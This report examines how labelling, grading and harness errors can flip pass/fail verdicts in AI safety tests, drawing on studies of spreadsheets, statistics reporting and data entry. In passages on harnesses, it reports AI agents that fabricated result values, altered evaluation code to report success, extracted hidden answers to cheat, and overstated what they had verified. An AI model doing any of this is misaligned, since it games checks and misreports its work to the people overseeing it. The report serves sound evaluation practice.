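Comparing two models adds another risk, because grading error rates may differ between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested two models on biology questions from a public benchmark. It measured a grader's quality by 1 − *m* − *f*, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. One grader scored 0.38 on the first model's answers and only 0.09 on the second's. Applying one model's error rates to both could reverse the comparison and still produce a convincing result. A log kept by hand carries a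 similar risk if different colleagues label the answers of the old and new versions.

### How many answers to read again

Rereading the answers avoids the need to estimate error rates. The recorded failures are quick to reread because there are only a handful. However, rereading only those can find false alarms but not misses, which are among the answers recorded as safe.

In the false pass where the log shows four harmful answers and 396 safe ones, the harmful count is at the limit, so a single hidden failure would change the verdict. If someone rereads a random sample of the 396, the chance that it includes one particular answer equals the share that they read. For a 95% chance of finding a single hidden failure, they would have to reread 377 of the 396, so they may as well reread them all.

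Several hidden failures are easier to detect. If *h* of the *N* recorded passes are really failures, the chance that a random sample of *s* answers includes at least one of them is approximately:

```
P(at least one found) = 1 - (1 - s/N)^h
```

The table uses the exact calculation for 396 recorded passes.

| Hidden failures | Answers to reread for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Share of recorded passes |
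|---|---|---|
| 1 | 377 | 95% |
| 2 | 308 | 78% |
| 4 | 208 | 53% |
| 10 | 102 | 26% |
| 17 | 63 | 16% |

A spot check of 100 answers would miss all four hidden failures in the example 31% of the time. If the check finds nothing, there could still be about ten hidden failures, since a sample of that size would miss all ten slightly more than 5% of the time. Together with the four failures already recorded in the log, that would make 14 harmful answers, or 3.5%. The check would therefore rule out a very high failure rate, but it would not confirm the pass.

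These figures are correct only if the second reader never makes a mistake. If the second reader overlooks one harmful answer in ten, even a full rereading has only a 90% chance of finding a single hidden failure. The second reader also needs the original transcript, because the pasted text in column F may be incomplete.

A team can improve its chance of finding a mislabeled failure by rereading the rows most likely to contain one. Refusals are usually short, so it might reread every long answer marked "safe" and only a sample of the short ones. This works if harmful answers are long, but the percentages in the table no longer apply, and an answer that lost its harmful part in pasting will be among the short ones.

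A random spot check is enough when only a large number of hidden failures could change the verdict. If the pass rule allowed 5%, or 20 harmful answers, a log that recorded four would be a false pass only if it hid at least 17 more. Rereading 63 random answers and finding no hidden failures would make that unlikely. Spot checks also work for faults that affect many rows. If a bad paste cut off one answer in five, comparing 14 random rows with the transcripts would have a 95% chance of revealing it. Spot checks are a poor way to find a formula that skips four labels, because only four rows are affected and their labels are correct. Comparing the formula with the words in column G can reveal that fault in minutes.

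With a limit of 1% and 400 requests, a spot check must be large to be reliable. Even if the log shows no harmful answers, the team would have to reread 180 of the 400 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five hidden failures that would reverse the verdict. If the log shows three or four failures, or if the rule allows none, only rereading every answer comes close to settling the verdict.

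## Why do the errors go unnoticed, and do they favour the expected result?

Rereading 400 answers takes hours, and a team that believes its log is correct has little reason to do it. Research on end-user programming (writing formulas or scripts for one's own work) suggests that this belief is often wrong. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) surveys this research and defines end-user programming by its purpose, not by the person's skill, so the term includes a professional engineer who writes a quick script to tally a safety log. The engineer may make fewer mistakes than a beginner, but is unlikely to test the script as carefully as code that customers will use.

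Most of the evidence on confidence and testing comes from spreadsheets, and applying it to safety logs is an extrapolation.

### Confidence without testing

Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked 80 business students to build a two-year income forecast from a written description. Thirty-five worked alone and the rest in groups of three. Afterwards, they estimated the probability that their spreadsheet contained an error. The students working alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made an error. When Panko showed one class the results and asked who thought their spreadsheet was correct, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

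The groups of three estimated an error rate of 13%, but 27% of their spreadsheets had errors. Their estimate was closer to the truth mainly because they made fewer errors, not because they were less confident. There were only 15 groups, so 27% is four spreadsheets.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. Panko cites a 1987 experiment by Brown and Gould in which nine highly experienced developers each built three spreadsheets. Errors appeared in 63% of the spreadsheets, and every developer made at least one. On average, the developers rated themselves "quite confident", the fourth point on a five-point scale. That rating is harder to compare with an error rate than a percentage would be.

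Feedback helps people judge their own accuracy more than experience does. Expert bridge players judge their chances well because they analyse the outcome of every hand. Blackjack dealers, who deal the cards without analysing the outcomes, judge no better than the public. Someone who never tests their spreadsheets can likewise work for years without any record of their mistakes.

Confidence also grows during the work. In Panko's second experiment, 55 students built two spreadsheets each. Their average estimate of the chance of an error fell from 49% before they started to 38% afterwards. The fall may have been partly justified, because people correct some mistakes as they work. But if errors in the two spreadsheets are independent, a 38% chance for each implies about a 62% chance of an error in at least one, and 84% of the students made an error in at least one.

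Panko had told about half of these students how many earlier participants failed at the same tasks. Seven of the 28 students who received this warning got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the 27 who didn't. The paper gives the significance level as 0.40, apparently a misprint, since the test statistic corresponds to 0.04 on a one-sided test and 0.08 on a two-sided one. This is weak evidence that the warning helps, but giving one takes very little effort.

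Some of the overconfidence may come from poor intuition about how small risks add up. The students put the chance of an error in any single cell at 12.5%. At that rate, the smaller of the two tasks, which needs 25 cells, has a 96.5% chance of containing an error. Yet before starting, they put the chance of an error in that spreadsheet at 34% without the warning and 53% with it. A tester who is 99% sure of each of a log's 400 labels could make the same mistake, since the chance that all of them are right is below 2%. In another experiment that Panko cites, people trusted a long, neatly formatted spreadsheet more than short or untidy ones, although a longer spreadsheet has more room for errors.

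Overconfidence would help to explain why people test so little. According to Panko, software projects spend about a third of their effort correcting errors after development, but organisations rarely require anyone to test a spreadsheet, and few spreadsheet developers test systematically. The surveys of spreadsheet testing date from 1987 to 1996, so habits may have changed. In *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?*, Panko calls it a "Grand Paradox" that organisations ignore spreadsheet risks even though every study has found unacceptable error rates.

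People may also skip testing for reasons unrelated to confidence. Ko and colleagues point out that testing takes time away from the task people care about. Those who skip it finish sooner, and usually nothing visibly goes wrong. A tester with a release the next morning may doubt the log but not have time to check it, and a warning about error rates won't change that.

### A wrong number that looks right

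Spreadsheets flag only some mistakes. If the label column in the example log is empty, J2 divides by zero and shows an error code. But if the COUNTIF formula counts the wrong word, J2 shows 1% instead of 2%, in the same format as a correct result. Ko and colleagues note that Excel tends to produce output even when a spreadsheet contains errors, and suggest that this may be one reason its users are overconfident.

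A tester needs some independent idea of the right result to recognise a wrong one. Software engineers call the source of that knowledge an oracle. In an ad hoc evaluation the oracle is usually the tester, who wrote the formula because they didn't know the answer. If a model that refuses nearly everything appeared to have a harmful rate of 60%, someone would check the result. But rates of 1% and 2% are both believable, and in the example the difference between them decides the verdict.

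Ko and colleagues cite studies in which spreadsheet users judged whether the values in cells were correct. Between 5% and 23% of the judgements were wrong, and users were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. Doubts should therefore carry more weight than approval, so if three colleagues think a rate looks fine and a fourth thinks it looks wrong, the team should check the formula.

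Seeing results immediately can make this worse. In two studies in the survey, people became significantly more overconfident when they saw their formulas' results without being told whether they were correct. A percentage in J2 that updates after every label gives the same kind of feedback.

### Judging progress without an answer key

A more recent experiment is closer to AI evaluation, because its participants were in effect building an automatic grader. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) gave 20 people a Google Sheets add-on that sends text to GPT-4o and enters the model's labels in the sheet. The participants wanted the model to rate the sentiment of tweets about Covid on a five-point scale, as they would themselves. They wrote a prompt, looked at the labels, revised the prompt and repeated this at least four times, with no reference labels for comparison. Each participant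 then labelled 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers used these labels to score every version of that person's prompt.

After four revisions, accuracy had risen for nine participants, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 55.3%. Yet the participants rated their satisfaction with the system's performance at 6.35 out of 7, and its helpfulness in improving their prompts at 6.4. They were rating the system, not estimating accuracy, but the helpfulness rating implies progress that most of them had not made.

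The safest conclusion from the experiment is that four rounds of revision brought no reliable improvement, and that the participants' satisfaction did not reflect this. The experiment doesn't show that revising a prompt makes it worse. One tweet out of 50 changes the accuracy by two percentage points, and if the revisions had made no real difference, chance would have raised about as many scores as it lowered. The participants also labelled the test tweets at the end of a long session with the model, when their own standards may have shifted.

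Reading more of the output may have helped. Accuracy rose for 6 of the 10 participants who received 50 labelled tweets per round, but for only 3 of the 10 who received 10 tweets. The participants who received fewer tweets were slightly more satisfied, though the difference was not statistically significant. The model's explanations did not seem to help. Accuracy rose for 2 of the 8 participants who used them and for 7 of the 12 who didn't. Both comparisons are weak because the groups were small. In each comparison, the less successful group also started with higher accuracy, which left more room for it to fall.

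Participants who saw the explanations also agreed more with one another at the end, which suggests that the model had influenced their judgement. Someone who reads a model's reasons while checking its safety labels may therefore be less independent than they seem. In an early trial of the experiment, which used extracts from scientific abstracts, the participant accepted nearly all the model's labels, perhaps because the material was too specialised to judge. A safety tester without training in chemistry could have the same difficulty judging an answer about making a toxin.

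### Do the errors lean one way?

Overconfidence explains why errors go unnoticed, but not why they would favour one result. They would do so only if people recorded or checked welcome results differently from unwelcome ones.

Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, describe a radiologist who mistook a button in a patient's throat for one on the patient's vest, where a button belonged. Similarly, a tester who has read a long run of refusals could mistake a harmful answer that opens with an apology for another refusal. One of the two psychologists also counted the recording errors in a small set of experiments and found that they favoured the researchers' hypotheses more often than chance would explain. The experiments were those at hand, not a random sample, and Rosnow and Rosenthal do not generalise beyond them.

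Published statistics provide much larger samples because outsiders can check them. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Anyone can recalculate the p-value from the other two numbers. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as "significant", so, as with a pass rule, a small error near the threshold can reverse the conclusion.

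Bakker and Wicherts (2011), in *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, checked 281 articles and found errors in about 18% of the results. In about 15% of the articles, at least one conclusion changed on recalculation, and these errors were often in line with the researchers' expectations. Bakker and Wicherts then asked the researchers whose articles contained errors for their raw data, to find out what had gone wrong. Gelman (2011), in *More bad news the misreporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, quotes their report that only 24% shared it.

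In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) used a program called statcheck to recalculate 258,105 p-values from eight journals. Of these, 9.7% did not match the test statistic and degrees of freedom reported with them. For 1.4% of all the p-values, the mismatch was a gross inconsistency, one that changed whether the result was statistically significant. The table gives these rates and the approximate counts they imply.

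| | Reported as significant | Reported as not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 197,639 | 52,432 |
| Gross inconsistencies | 1.56% | 0.97% |
| Approximate number | 3,080 | 510 |

Errors that made a result look significant were about six times as common as the opposite kind. How strongly the errors favoured significance depends on which number was wrong. If it was always the p-value, they favoured it very strongly, since about 5.6% of the results that should have been non-significant appeared as significant, while only 0.3% of those that should have been significant appeared as non-significant.

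But the mistake may be in the test statistic. If someone types 1.203 instead of 12.03, a correct significant result looks wrong when the p-value is recalculated. Such slips would affect more significant results than non-significant ones simply because journals print nearly four times as many. In that case, it is fairer to compare the error rates, 1.56% against 0.97%, which lean only modestly towards significant results. Only the raw data could show which number was wrong. Researchers also sometimes predict a non-significant result, so a significant result is not always the expected one.

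Nuijten and colleagues suggest three explanations for the lean and say that their data cannot distinguish between them:

- Biased recording. Researchers may round a p-value down to get below 0.05, which 20% of psychologists in an earlier survey admitted doing. In a safety log, a tester who hopes for a pass might enter a borderline answer as "safe".
- Selective rechecking. Researchers may make honest errors in both directions but look again only at results that surprise them. A safety team might reread the answers behind a fail and leave a pass alone.
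- Selective publication. Errors in both directions may survive in manuscripts, but journals are more likely to print the significant results. The nearest equivalent in safety testing is a team that repeats a test and reports only the best outcome. A model with a long-run harmful rate of 2% passes the example test about one time in ten, so it would pass at least one of three tests about a quarter of the time, even if every log was perfect.

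### Rereading only the failures

A team can recheck results selectively without being dishonest, and doing so can look like diligence. Suppose that a model gives five harmful answers to 400 requests, one more than the pass rule allows, and that the tester has a 1% chance of mislabelling each answer. On average, the log will show about nine failures, about four of them false alarms. The team is surprised, so it rereads every recorded failure and corrects the false alarms, but it does not reread the recorded passes.

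The model now passes if the tester missed even one of the five harmful answers:

```
P(false pass), nothing reread          = 0.1%
P(false pass), only failures reread    = 1 - 0.99^5 = 4.9%
```

Rereading makes the log more accurate by correcting about four wrong labels, but it also makes a false pass nearly 50 times as likely. Before the rereading, false alarms usually outnumbered misses and kept the recorded rate above the limit. Rereading reduces the false-alarm rate in the misclassification formula to zero but leaves the miss rate unchanged, so the recorded rate can only be correct or too low.

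Teams still have a good reason to reread the failures. At these error rates, a model with only two harmful answers would otherwise fail 76% of the time, and rereading eliminates that risk. The harm comes from not rereading the passes as well.

The effect is much larger when the first labels come from a weak automatic grader. Hu, Wei and Atluri found that GPT-5 missed more than half of the harmful cases. At the error rates they found, a log for a model with eight harmful answers would contain about 23 recorded failures, so the model would clearly fail. If people then reread only those 23 and removed the false alarms, about four would remain, and the model would pass about two times in three, assuming that the misses are independent.

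A developer may want the model to pass so that it can be released, but a red-teamer may want to find a way to break it. If a red-teamer reread every recorded pass and accepted every recorded failure, the only errors left would be false alarms. At a 1% error rate, a model with two harmful answers would then fail about 76% of the time, the same as with no rereading. This habit is probably rarer than rereading only the recorded failures, because it means rereading almost 400 answers instead of a handful.

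None of these studies measured whether recording errors in AI evaluation favour the expected result. The known errors in published AI safety results made some models look better than they were and others worse. This mix is poor evidence against bias, because a company has more reason to recheck a number that makes its product look bad. If developers do recheck selectively, they will mostly correct errors that make their models look worse and leave the flattering ones in the published results.

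A fairer test would be to take a random sample of rows from many logs, compare each label with its transcript, and check whether testers who hoped for a pass had higher miss rates than those who hoped for a failure.

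## Does automatic logging remove the problem?

Reviewers can compare labels with transcripts only if someone kept the transcripts. A harness, the software that runs a test and calls the grader, keeps them automatically. Most evidence about harness errors comes from tests of how well AI agents do jobs such as fixing code or rebooking flights. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. A test of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests is simpler and has fewer parts that can fail, so the error rates for agents don't apply directly to safety logs.

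### What a harness records

Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute, writes a log file for each run of a test. The file records the test, the date, the model and settings such as temperature. Each request has its own entry with the full conversation, the score and any error message. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar harness that gives each run a unique identifier and tags every call to the model with the task it belongs to.

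In the example with 400 requests, automatic logging would prevent several errors. Answer 137 couldn't lose its harmful half in a bad paste, because nobody would paste it. It couldn't end up beside request 138 either, because the software would save each answer with its request. If the tester switched models halfway through, the software would record the change even if the tester forgot to note it. But some errors could still return later, such as version 2.10 becoming 2.1 when someone exports the log to a spreadsheet to make a chart.

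Automatic logging eliminates typing slips if the software also assigns the labels, but those slips mainly cause false fails. False passes come mostly from faults that affect many rows at once, and a harness prevents only some of those faults.

Even a complete log may name the wrong model. Kapoor and colleagues found that on the day a new version of DeepSeek R1 came out, Together AI, a company that runs models for customers, started serving it under the old name. Another service, OpenRouter, could by default use a more compressed copy of a model for one call than for the next. A harness would record the same name every time. The resulting error is the same as when a tester forgets to record a change of model, except that here the tester has no way of knowing about the change.

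The harness can also affect the result, so the log should identify it too. In January 2026, METR moved its tests from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect and ran five models on the same tasks in both (METR, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while OpenAI's o3 had 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. The intervals for Sonnet 4.5 were so wide (56 to 247 minutes in Vivaria and 71 to 437 in Inspect) that chance could explain the gap. But o3 and an older model, GPT-4o, completed significantly more tasks in Vivaria, probably because Vivaria's prompts and tools suited them slightly better. On METR's newer set of tasks, the two harnesses gave nearly the same results.

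### One mistake in every row

A person labelling 400 answers makes scattered mistakes, whereas a script makes the same mistake every time the same conditions occur. Suppose the team replaces its graders with two lines of code that look for a refusal:

```
refusals = ["I can't", "I cannot", "I won't"]
label = "safe" if any(r in answer for r in refusals) else "harmful"
```

Answer 137 opens with a refusal, so the script labels it "safe". If three other harmful answers also open with a refusal, the script finds only four of the eight. These are misjudgements rather than recording errors, but they still cause the model to pass when it should fail.

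The same script can fail in the other direction. If the model writes "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the script looks for a straight one, it will label most refusals "harmful". The team would probably notice that error.

Failed calls are another source of repeated errors. Companies that run models limit how many calls a customer can make in a given time. Kapoor and colleagues found that when an agent reached this limit and neither retried nor reported the error, the harness marked its answer as wrong. This makes the model look worse in a test of ability, but the same failure could make it look better in a safety test, where a poorly written script would label an empty answer "safe" because it contains nothing harmful. If half of the 400 calls failed this way, a model that answers harmfully 2% of the time would give four harmful answers on average, or 1% of the total, and pass.

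Software can also misclassify a valid response. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents are supposed to leave the answer blank if they can't find the information. The instructions in the agent program that Kapoor and colleagues used were to give an answer but mark it as unsuccessful. When Claude Opus 4 tried to abstain by explaining what was missing, the benchmark counted the explanation as an answer, a mistake that anyone reading the transcript would have noticed.

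### Two scoring errors that understated the Claude models

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of such failures. The researchers read hundreds of agent logs from well-known benchmarks and leaderboards, grouped the problems they found, and checked the groups against published reports from METR, the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators. The catalogue covers scores that were too high, scores that were too low, and successful runs in which the agent did something dangerous. It doesn't show how often evaluations fail, because the researchers looked for failures rather than sampling evaluations at random. Several of them work for organisations that make software for reading logs, so they have an interest in concluding that reading logs is necessary.

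Two of the examples are scoring errors. In METR's tests, a bug in how a set of software tasks was scored led to a "16% underestimation" of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader accepted only numbers within a certain range. Some ranges were too narrow, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy came out 17% too low.

Both figures come from 2025 posts on the social network X, one by METR and one by Kapoor. Kirgis and colleagues don't give the scores before and after correction, or say whether the figures are percentages or percentage points. If the recorded accuracy were 50%, an understatement of 17% would mean a true accuracy of about 60%, while one of 17 percentage points would mean 67%.

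If METR's figure refers to the time horizon, which METR measures in minutes, it must be a percentage. If it refers to the share of tasks completed, it could be a percentage or a number of percentage points. METR's published estimates don't show which measure the figure refers to. METR estimated Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 113 minutes in 2025 and at 122 minutes on the original tasks in January 2026, an increase of only 8%.

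The list of updates on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes its regularization mistake but not this scoring bug. In January, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had an error.

### When half the tasks are flawed

Kirgis and colleagues' main case study is the airline section of τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer who wants to change or cancel a booking, and the agent must look up the reservation, follow the airline's policy and make the right changes in a database. The harness compares those changes with an answer key. The researchers used results for 13 models and applied a strict measure, the chance that a model succeeds at the same task five times in a row.

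They first looked for tasks that almost no model completed, and for tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. They then gave two language models the transcripts, the policy and the answer key, and asked whether each failure was the agent's fault. Finally, they checked every task by hand. They found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. The answer key for nine tasks conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy prohibited. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading.

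Without the flawed tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original score was 19.2 percentage points, or 48%, lower, and Kirgis and colleagues describe performance as understated by nearly 50%.

The researchers excluded the flawed tasks and did not rescore them, and the arithmetic shows what difference that makes. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 complete successes, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is equivalent to 10. The flawed tasks had contributed almost nothing to the score, so removing them nearly doubled it:

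```
all 50 tasks:          0.208 × 50 = 10.4
25 sound tasks:        0.400 × 25 = 10.0
25 flawed tasks:       10.4 - 10.0 = 0.4, or 1.6% of 25
```

The result shows that half of the test measured something other than the agents' ability, but not how many of those tasks the agents would have completed if the tasks had been sound. The method was also more likely to find errors that lowered the score, because the instructions told the language models to skip any run that the harness had marked as a success. It would have missed any wrong answer that a faulty answer key had accepted. A safety team that rereads only its recorded failures would miss the same kind of error.

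An error can also get into the test before the first run. Kapoor and colleagues evaluated several models on the same airline benchmark, using an agent program from the benchmark's official repository that showed each model a few worked examples. After spending about $1,000 on the runs, they discovered that the file of examples contained tasks from the test. They discarded all the results from that program.

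The harness had recorded every run correctly, and the scores would have looked normal in a table. The researchers found the leak with Docent, software that uses a language model to search transcripts for a behaviour the user describes. They conclude that nobody would have noticed the leak without automated log analysis. That is plausible for a project with 21,730 runs, but simply comparing the example file with the test set could have revealed the overlap before they spent anything.

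### Language models as graders

Many harnesses use a language model to grade the transcript. In a safety test, its grades can be much less accurate than a human's. For example, GPT-5 had a high miss rate in the study by Hu, Wei and Atluri.

The airline case study provides a second comparison, but its task was to find flawed test items rather than harmful answers. The table compares the manual check by Kirgis and colleagues with the results from two language models and from a team at Amazon that had examined the same benchmark separately.

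| Reviewer | Tasks flagged as flawed | Sound tasks flagged (of 25) | Flawed tasks missed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 9 | 1 |
| Amazon team | 24 | 4 | 5 |

The models missed few flawed tasks but wrongly flagged more than a third of the sound ones. They would work well as a first filter if a person checked everything they flagged. Their low miss rates may understate how many flaws they missed, because the manual check started from a list that the models had produced. The two human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks, so some of the models' apparent errors reflect disagreement about what counts as a flaw.

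Kapoor and colleagues checked Docent's flags by having people read samples of the flagged runs. The readers agreed with 87% of 49 flags on AssistantBench, 94% of 36 on the airline test and all 31 on CORE-Bench. These figures measure only false alarms. The researchers didn't measure the miss rate, which is more important for a safety test, because confirming that a long transcript contains no example of a behaviour takes much more work than confirming one flag.

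Newer models are still worse than people at some tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a borderline answer is harmful also requires judgement, but it is a different task, so the result is only a reason for caution.

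### Agents that write the scoring code or report the results

A tester can now ask an agent to write the scoring script, run the test and summarise the outcome. Nobody then has to type or copy anything, but the agent's summary may not match what it did.

Kapoor and colleagues give examples from CORE-Bench, where agents are supposed to run a paper's code and report the results. After a script failed, an agent using DeepSeek V3 edited the file and added made-up values. Another, using o4-mini, guessed the results from prior knowledge. A third, using GPT-5, calculated the results with a different method from the one in the instructions. A final report with only the numbers would not show how the agents got them.

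These are selected examples, but the AssistantBench results are closer to a rate. Docent searched those runs for final answers that an agent had presented as successful without finding all the information they depended on, such as a claim that a bar was wheelchair accessible when the agent had not checked. Among runs in which the agent did not abstain, Docent flagged 67% of the failed runs and 45% of the successful ones. Even if 13% of those flags were wrong, as the human check suggests, agents often reported more than they had established. These agents used models from 2025 to do web research, so the rate may be quite different for a current model summarising a safety log.

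Agents being tested can also interfere with scoring. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of their performance. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR warned that its estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, and that the prompts in the agent program can influence how often a model cheats.

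An agent asked to produce a working evaluation has a similar incentive to make the script finish and the output look right, although it wouldn't necessarily falsify someone else's safety results. Its judgement about what to measure is also doubtful. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

### Should a small test use a harness?

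The strongest argument for automatic logging is that it takes little work to set up and preserves evidence that a person would otherwise have to copy. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that, before they built their harness, setting up one agent benchmark could take a person a week. A test that sends 400 separate requests to a chatbot is far simpler. A tester who can write a short script could set it up in much less time, perhaps less than it takes to paste 400 answers by hand.

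However, a harness has its own faults, and a small team may be unable to diagnose them. Kapoor and colleagues waited months for a fix to a bug in their logging software. They also had to wait for an update to another program before they could set GPT-5's reasoning effort, because the program identified reasoning models by a pattern in their names and GPT-5 didn't match it.

Someone who fills in a log by hand has to look at every answer, and would probably notice 200 empty replies, or answers that start as refusals but then give instructions. A team with a harness can read the final percentage without opening a transcript. People trust neatly formatted results more, so automatic logging could even make them less likely to question a wrong verdict.

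But this is an argument for reading the answers, which people can do as easily in a harness as in a spreadsheet. METR combines automated runs with human review. It launches six runs per task, about 1,000 in all, which could in theory finish in a day. Language models, keyword searches and staff then flag suspicious runs, and several people review these and settle any changes to the scores. METR says the whole process, including restarts after technical failures, usually takes one to two weeks.

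For a test of 400 short answers, it is therefore better to have software store the answers and people read them. Reading everything is less realistic in tests of agents. The runs by Kapoor and colleagues produced 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 115,000 per run, although much of that is the same text sent to the model again at each step. At that scale, people have to rely on a model to choose what they read, so they won't see problems in the text it fails to select.

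### What a transcript allows that a label does not

A team that has the transcripts can correct a mistake in its scoring script and score the same answers again. Inspect has a command for this. Without transcripts, the team would have to repeat the test, and the model might no longer be available. When METR introduced its new set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some had been withdrawn.

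A transcript can also help distinguish a recording error from a misjudgement, if the log includes what the grader saw. Kirgis and colleagues recommend storing the grader's input, instructions and decision alongside the answer. Suppose answer 137 is wrongly labelled "safe". If the grader's input stops after the first paragraph, the software cut the answer off. If the input is complete, the grader misread it, and the team should look at the instructions.

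Researchers can later use stored conversations to measure behavior that the original pass or fail labels could not show. Kirgis and colleagues measured how often the agent gave in on 13 of the sound airline tasks where the simulated customer pressed it to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

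Transcripts can also contain private data, trade secrets or, in a safety test, working instructions for a crime, so a team may have to restrict who can read them. And a transcript can't fix a test that went wrong before the model answered. Kapoor and colleagues could see the leaked examples in their airline logs, but they couldn't work out what the models would have done without those examples.

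## Which checks on data entry and labelling reduce errors?

The best evidence on checking typed data comes from psychology laboratories and clinical trials, where people copy values from paper forms into a computer. None of the experiments involved AI evaluation, and the evidence applies most directly to labels that someone types from a grader's paper marks. If the grader types the label straight after reading the answer, there is no paper original to compare it with, so checking the label means reading the answer again.

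### Typing the labels twice

In double entry, two people type the same data, software lists the values that differ, and someone checks the original to settle each difference. In the other common methods, one person compares the screen with the paper by eye, or one person reads the paper aloud while another checks the screen.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry, checking by eye or no checking. Each student entered 30 sheets containing six types of data. Those who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who used double entry, and did not do significantly better than those who checked nothing. Because of their errors, 66% of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, which indicates how consistently a questionnaire's items measure the same thing.

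A later experiment tested checking separately from typing. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in 20 sheets of typed data and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate method. *Double Entry* (Maxim, Curtis and colleagues, 2015) reports the size of the difference and the time taken for 101 students who did the same kind of task, with 20 sheets of 26 values each. Barchard is an author of both papers, and the 101 students may be an early subset of the 412, so the two results shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

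| Method | Errors left, compared with double entry | Time, compared with double entry |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 1 | 100% |
| Reading aloud alone | 2 times as many | 75% |
| Checking by eye | 2.4 times as many | 69% |
| Reading aloud with a partner | 4.7 times as many | 63% |

Reading aloud with a partner left the most errors and took about 25% more working hours than double entry, because it occupies two people. It looks like the quickest method when the second person's time isn't counted.

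Checking by eye did far worse in the 2011 experiment than in this one. When double entry leaves almost no errors, a few more or fewer can greatly change a ratio like "30 times", so it is not a reliable guide. The double-entry software used by Maxim and colleagues also flagged out-of-range values, which the other groups had to spot for themselves, so some of double entry's advantage may come from the range check.

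Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates*, tested the methods at a Japanese kidney transplant registry. Two operators typed 560 forms containing 104,720 values and made 358 errors, or 0.34%. The table shows what share of those errors each method found. The last two columns apply the results to the 400 labels in the example log, assuming that the error rate is the same in both directions, that errors are independent and that every error found is corrected.

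| Check | Errors found | Errors left in 400 labels | Chance that a model with two harmful answers fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.4 | 16% |
| Reading aloud, same operator | 39.9% | 0.8 | 5% |
| Reading aloud, different operator | 59.5% | 0.6 | 2% |
| Double entry, same operator | 69.0% | 0.4 | 0.9% |
| Double entry, different operator | 88.3% | 0.2 | below 0.1% |

Double entry, the better method, took 29% longer than reading aloud (74.8 hours versus 57.9). Both methods worked better with a second person, but someone working alone still found more errors by retyping the data than a second person found by reading it aloud.

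Double entry can also go wrong when someone resolves the mismatches between the two sets of entries. Barchard and colleagues found that whenever students using double entry made errors, they had made the two sets match, sometimes introducing a new error. They suggest giving the mismatches to a new person, who should focus on the original sheet. In a log, that person should check the grader's mark rather than copy one typed label over the other.

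### Four sites with the same forms

Field data show how much the need for double entry varies. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* (Shaffer, Doumbia and colleagues, 2018) describes a malaria study at four sites that used the same forms and database. Two clerks typed every paper form without seeing each other's entries, and a supervisor resolved any differences by checking the original form. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

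| Site | Values entered | Errors before correction | Participants with an error | Errors per affected participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambissara, The Gambia | 1,432,503 | 0.015% | 8% | 1.7 |
| Madina Fall, Senegal | 1,475,704 | 0.027% | 17% | 1.3 |
| Dangassa, Mali | 1,505,300 | 1.5% | 44% | 35 |
| Dioro, Mali | 1,058,853 | 2.1% | 44% | 33 |

The highest rate was about 140 times the lowest. A team that uses an average error rate from someone else's study could misjudge its own rate by a similar factor.

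At the two sites in Mali, the affected participants had more than 30 errors each. This looks more like a problem with whole forms, such as a form typed under the wrong participant's number, than scattered typing slips, although Shaffer and colleagues don't give a cause. Double entry helps catch this kind of fault, which matters because errors with a shared cause are the main source of false passes. If one typist skips a row and shifts 50 labels by one place, the two typists' columns will differ wherever a "harmful" label has moved.

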